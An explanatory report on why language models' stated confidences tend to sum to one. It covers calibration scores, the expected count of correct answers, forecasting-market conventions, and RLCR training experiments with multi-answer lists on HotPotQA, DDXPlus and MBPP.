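# Why language models' stated confidences tend to sum to one, and what this does when one answer or several may be correct

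## What a confidence is, and when confidences must sum to one

A language model, a program that answers questions by generating text, can attach a probability to each answer it gives. Stated confidences are probabilities that the model writes in its reply, and people use them to decide which answers to accept and which to check. The question determines what the confidences for several answers should add up to. The two questions below are close to an illustrative pair in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026). The confidences are made up.

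| Candidate answer | What is the active ingredient in Tylenol? | Which over-the-counter drug can I take for a headache? |
|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Ibuprofen | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Aspirin | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.80 |

The Tylenol question is a single-label question because it has exactly one correct answer, acetaminophen (called paracetamol outside North America). The headache question is a multi-label question because several answers can be correct at once. All three drugs relieve headaches, so each should get a high confidence. The total of 2.80 is as sensible as the 1.00 beside it, because it is the expected number of suitable drugs on the list.

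### Two conditions for a total of one

Modern probability theory rests on axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. Under these axioms, no chance is negative, the full set of possibilities has a chance of 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the chance that one or the other happens is the sum of their chances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*, 2002). So if at most one of K candidate answers can be correct, the sum of their chances is the chance that one of them is correct. If exactly one must be correct, the sum is 1.

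Answers are mutually exclusive if they cannot be correct together, and a list of answers is exhaustive if it must contain a correct one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to language models in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They state that confidences in mutually exclusive answers should total at most 1, and exactly 1 only when the list is exhaustive.

When a list may omit the correct answer, its confidences should sum to less than one. If there is a 10% chance that Tylenol's ingredient is something other than the three drugs in the table, their confidences should total 0.90. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave several models 70 descriptions of patients, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. In 18 of the 70 cases, the list did not include the reference diagnosis. Someone who knew only that proportion should give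 each list confidences totalling 52/70, or about 0.74. The researchers normalised the models' written probabilities, meaning they rescaled them to sum to one over the listed options. This suits the 52 complete lists, but on the other 18 it would give wrong diagnoses a total confidence of one. In a second version of the test, they added "None of the above" to every list, which made every list exhaustive.

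When answers can be correct together, adding their chances counts some possibilities twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a fair die. The chance of an odd number is 1/2 and the chance of a number below four is also 1/2, but a roll of 1 or 3 is both, so the chance of getting at least one of the two is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6. The two chances sum to one only by coincidence, since a roll of 1 fits both descriptions and a roll of 4 fits neither. The sum must be one when the answers are mutually exclusive and the list is exhaustive.

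Philosophers have long argued that people should obey these rules because breaking them can lead to a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a bettor with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If credences are fair prices, the bettor will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The bettor then spends $105 on two tickets that together pay $100 whether the claim is true or false, a loss of $5.

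This betting test catches a total above one on a single-label question, but not a total that is too low on a multi-label question. If a model gives each of three suitable drugs a confidence of 1/3, its confidences are far too low but break no axiom, because someone could coherently believe that only one of the three works and have no idea which. A total of one on a list that may lack the answer is also coherent, but it implies a mistaken certainty that the list is complete. To catch either error, an evaluator needs a record of which answers turned out to be correct.

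### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) defines a model as calibrated if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the answers to which it gives that probability are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its average confidence is lower. Madrid-García and colleagues report this difference for models that return a probability for each option directly, without writing text. On 172 Spanish examination questions, Microsoft-Decision-1 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.950 and got 87.8% of them right, a difference of +0.072. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.928 and got 97.7% right, a difference of −0.049. A third model, Jev, was almost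 exactly calibrated on the examination (−0.015) but overconfident by 0.159 on the patient descriptions, where it was right half the time. A model's overconfidence on one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) defines overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as the average shortfall from 1 on correct ones, so a model can have a lot of both at once. In this report, the words refer instead to the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

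Calibration alone does not make confidences useful. Wenger and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no task in which half the correct answers are yes. A classifier that always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this task, but its confidences don't help a user decide which answers to trust. Evaluators therefore usually report more than one score.

### Three scores, worked on four answers

Suppose a model gives four answers, two of which are correct:

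| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 (correct) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 (wrong) | 0.49 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 (correct) | 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 (wrong) | 0.04 |

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The four squared differences sum to 0.90, so the score is 0.225. Lower is better, and always stating a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

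The Brier score has a property that most of the later argument depends on: its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the real chance. Let p be the real chance that an answer is correct and q the confidence that the model states. With chance p the answer is correct and costs (1 − q)²; with chance 1 − p it is wrong and costs q². The expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

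The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what the model states. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best only by honestly stating p. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues built a training method on this score, rewarding a model for a correct answer and subtracting the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome.

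The derivation treats each answer separately, so the best confidences under the Brier score sum to whatever the real chances sum to. For example, if a headache drug has a 0.9 chance of being suitable, stating 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.09. If a model instead divides a total confidence of 1 equally among three drugs, it states 1/3 for this drug, and the expected penalty is about 0.41.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures only calibration. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With two bins split at 0.5, answers A and B have an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.5, a difference of 0.3. Answers C and D have an average confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.5, a difference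 of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.25.

In this example, the high bin is overconfident and the low bin is underconfident. The ECE does not show this because it discards the direction of each gap, a limitation that *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. It is 0.05 with all four answers in one bin, but 0.40 with ten equal-width bins, where each answer is in its own bin. Small samples also raise the ECE. In simulations for *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), each answer was correct with exactly the probability stated, yet the ECE was still above zero because the accuracy in a small bin is a noisy estimate.

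However the evaluator chooses the bins, ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy over the whole set. A way of writing the formula given in *Beyond ECE* (2026) makes this easy to see. Write c for an answer's confidence and z for its outcome, 1 or 0. A bin's weight is its number of answers divided by N, the number of answers in all, and multiplying by that weight turns the bin's averages back into sums:

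ECE = (1/N) × [ |sum of (z − c) in bin 1| + |sum of (z − c) in bin 2| + … ].

The absolute value of a total is never larger than the total of the absolute values, because positive and negative terms can cancel only if they meet before the signs come off. Hence

ECE ≥ (1/N) × |sum of (z − c) over all answers| = |accuracy − average confidence|.

In the example, average confidence is 0.55 and accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE must be at least 0.05, and with two bins it is 0.25. The ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction. Wenger and colleagues prove the same bound using their own measures of overconfidence, weighted by how often the model is wrong, and underconfidence, weighted by how often it is right. If a model lists three suitable drugs on every question and gives each a confidence of 1/3, so that the three sum to one, its average confidence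 is 1/3 and its accuracy is 1. Its ECE is then at least 2/3, however the answers are binned.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs (A over B, A over D and C over D), but C at 0.4 is below B at 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4. Assigning confidences at random gives 0.5 on average.

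AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every number would leave it at 0.75. Normalising each question separately can change the order, because the divisor differs between questions. A correct headache drug at 0.95 drops to 0.34 when divided by its question's total of 2.80. It then ranks below a wrong answer at 0.40 on a single-label question whose total was already one.

Comparing two models by Brier score or ECE needs some care, because the more accurate model can score better even when both state the same confidences. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers models that give every answer the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.9, a model with 80% accuracy has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17, while a model with 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. When the researchers compared pairs of real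 models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighted the answers to equalise accuracy, many apparent advantages in calibration shrank and some reversed.

### Softmax and sigmoid

Models produce raw scores internally, which can be any number, positive or negative. Two functions commonly turn these into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them, so the outputs are shares of a whole. Sigmoid treats each score x separately and returns 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Applied to the same three scores, they give:

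| Score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.11 |

If the middle score rises from 1 to 2, the top answer's softmax share falls from 0.67 to 0.47, while its sigmoid stays at 0.88 because its own score hasn't changed. Softmax therefore suits questions where exactly one of the listed answers is correct. Sigmoid values don't have to sum to one, so they suit multi-label questions, where several answers may be correct, but we would still have to test whether 0.88 is a well-calibrated probability.

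### Three things called a model's confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for token probabilities, for the share of repeated samples that give a particular answer, and for numbers the model states. These measures differ in whether they must sum to one.

At each step of writing, a language model scores every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. Lin and colleagues point out that this measures uncertainty about wording. "Acetaminophen" and "It's acetaminophen" make the same claim, but they must share a total probability of one with every other possible answer, so each paraphrase of a claim can have a low probability if there are many of them. Two correct drugs must share that total too. The probability of the text "ibuprofen"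 is the chance that the model will write it, not the chance that ibuprofen is a suitable answer.

The sample share avoids the problem of paraphrase. An evaluator asks the same question many times, groups replies that mean the same thing, and counts the replies in each group. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) defines one such measure as the size of each group divided by the total size of all the groups. Each reply belongs to exactly one group, so the shares sum to one whatever the question.

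Wang and colleagues' two headache questions show how a correct answer can get a low share of the samples when other answers are also correct. In their illustration, 18 of 20 samples are correct on each question. On the Tylenol question, all 18 say acetaminophen, so its share is 0.9. On the question about any suitable drug, 6 say acetaminophen and 12 say ibuprofen, so acetaminophen's share is 0.3. They found the same pattern in experiments. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six, while average confidence, measured by agreement between samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

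The confidences in the table at the start are stated numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) obtained such numbers in *Just Ask for Calibration* by asking for one, two or four guesses in a single reply, with a probability that each was correct. A reply can as easily contain 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, which sum to 2.80, as 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, which sum to one. The model does choose the digits through softmax, which makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one. A higher probability of writing "0.95" for ibuprofen therefore leaves less for writing "0.34" in the same place, but softmax does not limit the number the model can then write for aspirin. Since the mathematics does not fix the total of stated confidences, trained models that tend to make it one must do so because of what they have learned.

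## Working out what the confidences should add up to

To judge whether a stated total is too high or too low, an evaluator needs the true total S, the sum of the listed answers' real chances of being correct. S equals the expected number of correct answers on the list, so the evaluator can estimate it by counting correct answers, even though nobody can observe the chances directly.

### Why the true total is an expected count

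Number the answers 1 to K and let p₁, p₂ and so on be their real chances of being correct. Let z₁ be 1 if answer 1 turns out correct and 0 if it turns out wrong, and likewise for the others. The number of correct answers on the list is z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K. The average value of z₁ is 1 × p₁ + 0 × (1 − p₁), which is just p₁. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

expected number of correct answers = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = S.

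The proof doesn't assume that the answers exclude one another or that they are independent (meaning that learning whether one is correct leaves the chances of the others unchanged). It works because an average over possible outcomes is a weighted sum, whose terms can be added in any order. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Great Expectations* (2015), a chapter of a mathematics textbook, proves the theorem for any collection of events and illustrates it with guests who get their hats back in random order. Each of n guests has a 1/n chance of getting the right hat, so on average one guest does, however many there are. This holds even though the guests' results are linked, since if all but one have the right hats, the last must too.

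The headache drugs from the first table had chances of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. Here is one made-up way those chances could arise for a particular person:

| Drugs that are suitable | Chance | Number suitable | Chance × number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.87 | 3 | 2.61 |
| Acetaminophen and ibuprofen only | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Ibuprofen and aspirin only | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Acetaminophen only | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
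| None | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.80 |

The rows that include acetaminophen add up to 0.95, its chance of being suitable, and the rows for each of the other two drugs likewise add up to that drug's chance. The expected count is 2.80, the sum of the three chances. If the three drugs were independent, the chance that all three are suitable would fall to about 0.81 and the chance that none is would fall to 0.00025, but the expected count would still be 2.80.

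S is an average, so it need not be a possible count, just as the average roll of a fair die is 3.5. On a single-label question with no duplicate answers, the count is either 0 or 1, so S is the chance that the list contains the correct answer. In one experiment in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), S was about 0.27 for lists of three. One marked list isn't enough to estimate a question's S, but a batch of them gives a good estimate of the average S across questions. If 50 lists contain 60 correct answers in total, the average S is about 1.2.

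### What to ask of a list

Whether two answers can both be right depends more on the wording of the question than on its subject. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The doctor suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone and treats them as rival explanations. The doctor might also order a blood count and a urine test, and both would be appropriate. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.3 would be reasonable for the two diagnoses, and 0.95 for each of the two tests, so the totals for the same patient could be 0.90 for the diagnoses and 1.90 for the tests.

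What counts as correct matters as much as the wording. DDXPlus, one of the datasets Puri and colleagues used, has a differential diagnosis as its reference answer, meaning a set of conditions that are plausible given what is known. Tuberculosis and pneumonia can both be in that set, in which case both count as correct even if the patient has only one of them. S would be lower if an evaluator marked the same list against the disease the patient actually had.

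If the answers exclude one another, S is 1 minus the chance that they are all wrong. A "yes" and a "no" can't both be wrong, so S is 1. Three guesses at an open question usually can all be wrong, which puts S below 1, unless the list includes an option such as "none of the above" that covers every other answer.

Confidences can correctly add up to more than one when two of the listed answers mean the same thing. If a list for the Tylenol question includes both acetaminophen and paracetamol, which are names for the same drug, and the marker accepts either, each has a 0.90 chance of being correct. Together they contribute 1.80 to the total, even though the question has only one correct answer. A model that keeps its total at one and rates the two names equally can give each no more than 0.50. The simplest remedy is to merge duplicates before adding up the confidences, and to keep the full 0.90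 for the merged answer.

When answers differ in their level of detail, S also depends on which levels the marker accepts. Suppose a list contains "lung infection" with a chance of 0.7 and "tuberculosis of the lungs" with a chance of 0.4. The general answer is right whenever the specific one is, so its chance must be at least as high. If the marker accepts both, S is 1.1. If the marker wants a named disease, "lung infection" is always marked wrong and S is 0.4.

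So we can't settle S without knowing how someone will mark the answers. Puri and colleagues marked diagnoses by exact string match, so if the reference lists a condition under one name, any other name for it is marked wrong. For programming tasks, they counted two programs as different if their syntax trees (diagrams of a program's structure) differed. Under this rule, two of the three programs in one of their examples count as separate answers, though a reader might call them the same. Both convert the two numbers to text and compare the lengths, and they differ mainly in which intermediate results they store.

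Once duplicates are merged, the answers to the other two questions narrow S down:

| Can two be right? | Can all be wrong? | True total S |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Exactly 1 |
| No | Yes | Below 1, by the chance that all are wrong |
| Yes | No | Above 1, up to K |
| Yes | Yes | Anywhere from 0 to K |

Most open-ended multi-label questions belong in the bottom row, where logic alone doesn't even say which side of one the total should be on.

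### How forecasting platforms handle the choice

Forecasting websites face the same problem whenever a question has several possible answers. On Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, the person who creates a multiple-choice question can turn on a setting called `shouldAnswersSumToOne`. When it is on, the site adjusts the probabilities to total 100%, and the creator must divide exactly 100% among the answers at the end. When it is off, several answers can be right, and the creator resolves each separately as YES or NO.

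Metaculus, which collects probabilities rather than bets, uses its multiple-choice format only for questions where exactly one option will occur, such as who will win a presidential election. The probabilities in each forecast must total 100%. If someone's total is 98.5%, a button called Auto-sum distributes the missing 1.5% in proportion to the numbers already entered. Metaculus also has question groups, which put several related questions on one page and score each separately. The community's forecasts in a group don't have to total 100%, even when only one of the outcomes can occur.

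Confidences should total one if the answers exclude one another and the list is complete. The platforms' documentation differs in how fully it covers these two conditions. Kalshi's *EventData* describes a setting called `mutually_exclusive`, under which at most one market in an event can resolve to yes. The true total therefore can't exceed one, but it could be lower, because the setting doesn't guarantee that any of the listed markets will resolve to yes.

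Polymarket needs both conditions because of a trade it allows. A Yes share pays out if an outcome happens, and a No share pays out if it doesn't. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* explains that, in events where only one outcome can win, a trader can convert a No share in one outcome into a Yes share in each of the others. With the outcomes Trump, Harris and Other, a No share in Other becomes a Yes share in Trump and a Yes share in Harris. This swap is fair only if exactly one outcome wins. If two of the others won, the new shares would pay twice as much as the old one. If the winner were missing from the list, the old share would pay and the new ones would be worthless. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, state both requirements for Polymarket's sets of outcomes. When new candidates might appear after trading starts, Polymarket adds blank placeholders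 and an explicit "Other".

Polymarket Guide's *Market Types* gives the example "Who will Trump meet with in 2025?" Several names could resolve to Yes, so their prices didn't need to total $1, whereas the prices for the winner of the 2028 presidential election usually total $1.

### The cost of forcing the total to one

Suppose a model's K confidences always sum to one, while the real chances sum to S. The average confidence is then 1/K and the average chance is S/K. The average error, confidence minus chance, is

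(1 − S)/K.

The model can't change this by dividing its confidences differently. It can only choose which answers take most of the error.

To find the least harmful choice, let d be the error on a single answer, q − p, and let m be the average error (1 − S)/K. Only the (q − p)² part of an answer's expected Brier score depends on what the model states, so the extra loss on the list is the average of d². Any set of numbers obeys

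average of d² = m² + average of (d − m)².

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when every answer has the same error m. The best confidences that still sum to one are therefore

q = p + (1 − S)/K

for every answer, and the extra Brier loss is at least ((1 − S)/K)². For lists of three, where the average confidence is always 0.333, this gives:

| True total S | Average real chance | Shift in each confidence | Smallest extra Brier loss |
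|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.090 | +0.243 | 0.059 |
| 1.00 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.30 | 0.767 | −0.433 | 0.188 |

These losses are large compared with the scores of a model that states the true chances. If each of three answers has a 0.09 chance of being correct, stating 0.09 for each gives an expected Brier score of 0.082. Stating 1/3 for each, so that the confidences sum to one, raises it to 0.141. If each answer has a 0.767 chance, stating 0.767 gives 0.179 and stating 1/3 gives 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 for every answer.

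The formula for the best confidences doesn't keep them between 0 and 1. If the real chances are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3, subtracting 0.433 from each makes the third confidence negative. The best confidences the model can state are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which give a loss of 0.197 instead of 0.188. Keeping confidences between 0 and 1 can't reduce the loss, so 0.188 is still a valid lower bound.

Normalising by division, the usual method, is also worse than adding the same amount to each answer. If three answers have real chances of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, which sum to 0.27, dividing each by 0.27 gives 0.56, 0.30 and 0.15, with an extra loss of 0.074. Most of that loss comes from overstating the leading answer by 0.41, and users are most likely to act on that answer.

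When exactly one answer must be correct, though, correcting the total helps. Metaculus says that requiring forecasts to sum to 100% makes them more accurate, and the same equation supports this for one kind of correction, subtracting the same amount from every forecast. If someone's forecasts for three options total 1.2 but the real chances sum to 1, subtracting 0.067 from each forecast removes the m² term and lowers the loss by 0.0044. This holds whatever the individual chances are, provided no forecast drops below zero.

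Dividing the confidences by their sum has no such guarantee. Suppose the real chances are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the forecaster states 0.80, 0.20 and 0.20. Dividing by the sum, 1.2, brings the two small numbers closer to the real chances but lowers the large one from 0.80, which was correct, to 0.67. The extra loss rises from 0.0067 to 0.0089.

### Which way the error goes

Forcing the confidences to sum to one makes the model overconfident on average on hard single-label questions, where the list often misses the correct answer, and underconfident on average on multi-label questions with S above one.

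S can also be below one on a multi-label question if the model does badly enough on it. Puri and colleagues trained a model to list three answers with a confidence for each. It averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per list on DDXPlus, where several can count as correct, and 1.38 correct programs per list on a set of basic programming tasks. Confidences that sum to one would therefore be too high by an average of 0.077 per diagnosis and too low by an average of 0.127 per program. To predict the direction of the error, an evaluator needs to know whether several answers may be correct and also have some idea of how many of the listed answers the model gets right.

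An average S close to one can be misleading too. Suppose each question has three answers, and S is 0.5 on the hard half of the questions and 1.5 on the easy half. The average S is exactly 1, so if the confidences are forced to sum to one, overconfidence on the hard questions cancels underconfidence on the easy ones and the average error is zero. The Brier loss squares the errors, so they don't cancel, and forcing the sum still adds at least 0.028 to the loss on every question. It is better to estimate S separately for groups of questions that are likely to differ.

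All of this concerns the average over the listed answers. The leading answer can go the other way if the model spreads its confidence too evenly:

| Answer | Real chance | Stated confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Next | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| Last | 0.03 | 0.20 | +0.17 |
| Total | 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.02 |

The model is overconfident by less than 0.01 on average over all three answers, but underconfident by 0.40 on the leading answer alone. Both results are correct, so anyone reporting overconfidence or underconfidence has to specify which answers they measured.

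Forcing the confidences to sum to 1.00 instead of the correct 0.98 does almost no harm in this example. It accounts for only (0.02/3)², or about 0.00004, of the extra Brier loss of 0.084. The rest comes from how the model divided its confidence among the answers.

### The chance that at least one answer is right

A user who plans to check every answer on a list may care more about the chance that at least one is correct than about each confidence. S doesn't give this chance directly, because a list with three correct answers adds three to the count, while a list with one adds only one. In the headache example, the chance of at least one suitable drug is 0.98, the chance of at least two is 0.95 and the chance of all three is 0.87. These chances add up to S, 2.80, because a case with three suitable drugs counts towards all three of them.

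If the answers exclude one another, the chance of at least one correct answer is simply the sum, S. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is the product of their separate chances of being wrong, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K).

Puri and colleagues use both formulas to compute a confidence for a whole list, taking the sum on datasets with one correct answer and the product formula on datasets that allow several. In their example, a model assesses an underweight patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood, and gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. These sum to 1.0, so if only one condition could be correct, they would imply that the list is certain to contain it. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.706, which leaves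 about a 29% chance that the whole list is wrong.

Independence is a strong assumption. Conditions with similar symptoms probably tend to appear on the same differential diagnosis, so if one is missing, the others are more likely to be missing too. The real chance would then be below 0.706. In the headache example, the product formula gives a 1 in 4,000 chance that no drug is suitable, while the table above gives 1 in 50.

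Without any assumption about how the answers are related, the individual chances still set limits. A list is at least as likely to contain a correct answer as its best answer is to be correct, and no more likely than the sum allows:

largest p ≤ chance of at least one ≤ the smaller of 1 and S.

For confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the chance that at least one answer is correct is between 0.4 and 1. It is 0.4 if the second and third answers are correct only when the first is too, and 1 if no two are ever correct together. For the headache drugs, the range is only 0.95 to 1, because one answer alone has a 0.95 chance of being correct.

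If a model's confidences always sum to one, neither formula can give a low chance that the list contains a correct answer. Adding the confidences always gives 1. The product formula gives its lowest value when the confidences are equal. For three answers, that value is 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.704, so even a list whose answers are probably all wrong would appear to have at least a 70% chance of containing a correct one.

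## Checking a trained model for the pull towards one

The main evidence that trained models give confidences that sum to one comes from a single experiment. Puri and colleagues published it in March 2026, and it also appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Escaping the Mode*. They trained a language model to list three answers with a confidence for each, and rewarded it for honest confidences. On two of their three datasets, the leading answer's confidence was at least as well calibrated as that of a model trained to give one answer. On the third, where most lists contained no correct answer, it was much worse, which the researchers attributed to the confidences still summing to one.

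### The single-answer method

The experiment extends reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt does not raise the score.

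Damani and colleagues therefore subtract a Brier penalty. With z for the outcome (1 or 0) and q for the stated confidence, as before,

reward = z − (q − z)².

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 costs nothing, so it might seem that a model could do well by giving answers it is sure are wrong. To see why it can't, let p be the chance that the answer is correct. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as the first section showed, so the expected reward is

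p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². An answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09, and one that is certainly wrong earns 0. The model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's real chance of being correct.

The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, does not work here. Its penalty is −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct therefore gets an average reward of 0.10 − 0.325 = −0.225, even with an honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, so on hard questions answering wrongly on purpose gets a higher reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues,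 2026) examines the same danger in a wider family of rewards, which use one function to score confidence in correct answers and another for wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from a dataset they called HotPotQA-Modified. Each question in the original HotPotQA comes with ten paragraphs. Two contain facts that must be combined to answer it, and the other eight are distractors on related subjects. The modified version removes none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, and always leaves eight paragraphs. The model can therefore only guess at many of the answers.

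On test questions that kept both necessary paragraphs, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other datasets, its average ECE was 0.21 compared with 0.46, so the improvement only partly carried over.

Damani and colleagues also looked at totals, but across several replies sampled separately for the same question, not within a list. They averaged the confidences given to each distinct answer and added up those averages. On HotPotQA the totals clustered around one. On datasets outside the training data they went above one, although only one answer could be correct. The model wrote each reply without access to the others, so it couldn't have adjusted its confidences to fit together. A total near one can therefore come from separate judgements that are about right. Such a total is harder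 to interpret in a list, because the model writes the second and third confidences with the first already in its context.

### From one answer to three

Puri and colleagues extended the reward to a list of K answers. It adds up the correct answers and subtracts the average Brier penalty. For three answers,

reward = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) − ⅓ × [(q₁ − z₁)² + (q₂ − z₂)² + (q₃ − z₃)²].

With K = 1 this is the RLCR reward again. Its expected value for three answers is

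S − (average of p(1 − p)) − (average of (q − p)²).

Only the last term depends on the stated confidences, and it is zero when each answer's confidence equals its real chance of being correct. So the reward favours a total of one only when S is one. Better answers still increase the reward, because raising one answer's chance by 0.1 adds 0.1 to S and at most about 0.03 to the middle term.

The calibration part of this reward is small compared with the correctness part. For a list with a true total of 0.27, forcing the confidences to sum to one lowers the reward by at least 0.059, according to the formula in the previous section, while finding one more correct answer raises it by a whole point.

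The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, and asked it for exactly three different answers. A list with a repeated answer received no reward. The model went through the training data once, writing 32 replies to each prompt.

They used three datasets. HotPotQA-Modified is single-label, so at most one of a model's answers to a question can be correct. DDXPlus consists of patients' symptoms and medical histories, and any condition in the reference differential diagnosis counts as correct. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) consists of tasks that require short Python programs, and many programs can pass the tests for the same task. For each dataset they compared four kinds of training, in which the model gave either one answer or three and was rewarded either for correctness alone or for correctness with the Brier penalty.

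### Worse calibration on the hardest dataset

Scores for a whole list depend on how many answers it has, so the researchers compared single-answer and three-answer models only on the highest-ranked answer. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the Brier score for that answer.

| Training | HotPotQA-Modified | DDXPlus | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.48, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.56, 0.55 |
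| One answer, RLCR | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.02, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.38, 0.30 | 0.16, 0.27 | 0.54, 0.51 |
| Three answers, RLCR | 0.31, 0.22 | 0.01, 0.24 | 0.37, 0.38 |

On DDXPlus, moving from one answer to three barely changed RLCR's ECE, which went from 0.02 to 0.01. On MBPP, the ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37. On HotPotQA-Modified, the ECE worsened from 0.13 to 0.31 and the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.22.

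Puri and colleagues were surprised by the HotPotQA result and inspected the model's output. They concluded that the model came to the task with a strong tendency, or prior, to make the confidences on a list sum to one. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the correct answer, so on most questions well-calibrated confidences would total less than one. Training did not remove the tendency, though in principle it could have.

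Making the confidences sum to one could easily produce the reported ECE of 0.31. In the previous section's example, where the true total was 0.27, it raised the leading answer's confidence by 0.243 or 0.41, depending on the method.

The other scores on HotPotQA-Modified also suggest that the calibration reward did not lower the totals there from about one to about 0.27. A drop that large should have greatly reduced the calibration errors too, but RLCR had an ECE of 0.21 over all three answers, hardly better than the 0.22 from training on correctness alone. For the confidence that the list contained a correct answer, the ECE was 0.44 with RLCR and 0.47 with training on correctness alone. On DDXPlus, the same change in reward cut the first error from 0.10 to 0.04 and the second from 0.13 to 0.02.

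The two RLCR models differed in more than the number of answers, however. Under the single-answer prompt, the model has to write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating a confidence. In the three-answer format, it goes straight from the reasoning to the answers and their confidences. When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis from their own trained model at test time, its ECE on HotPotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. An effect that size would explain about a third of the rise from 0.13 to 0.31. But the lack of an analysis did no visible harm on DDXPlus.

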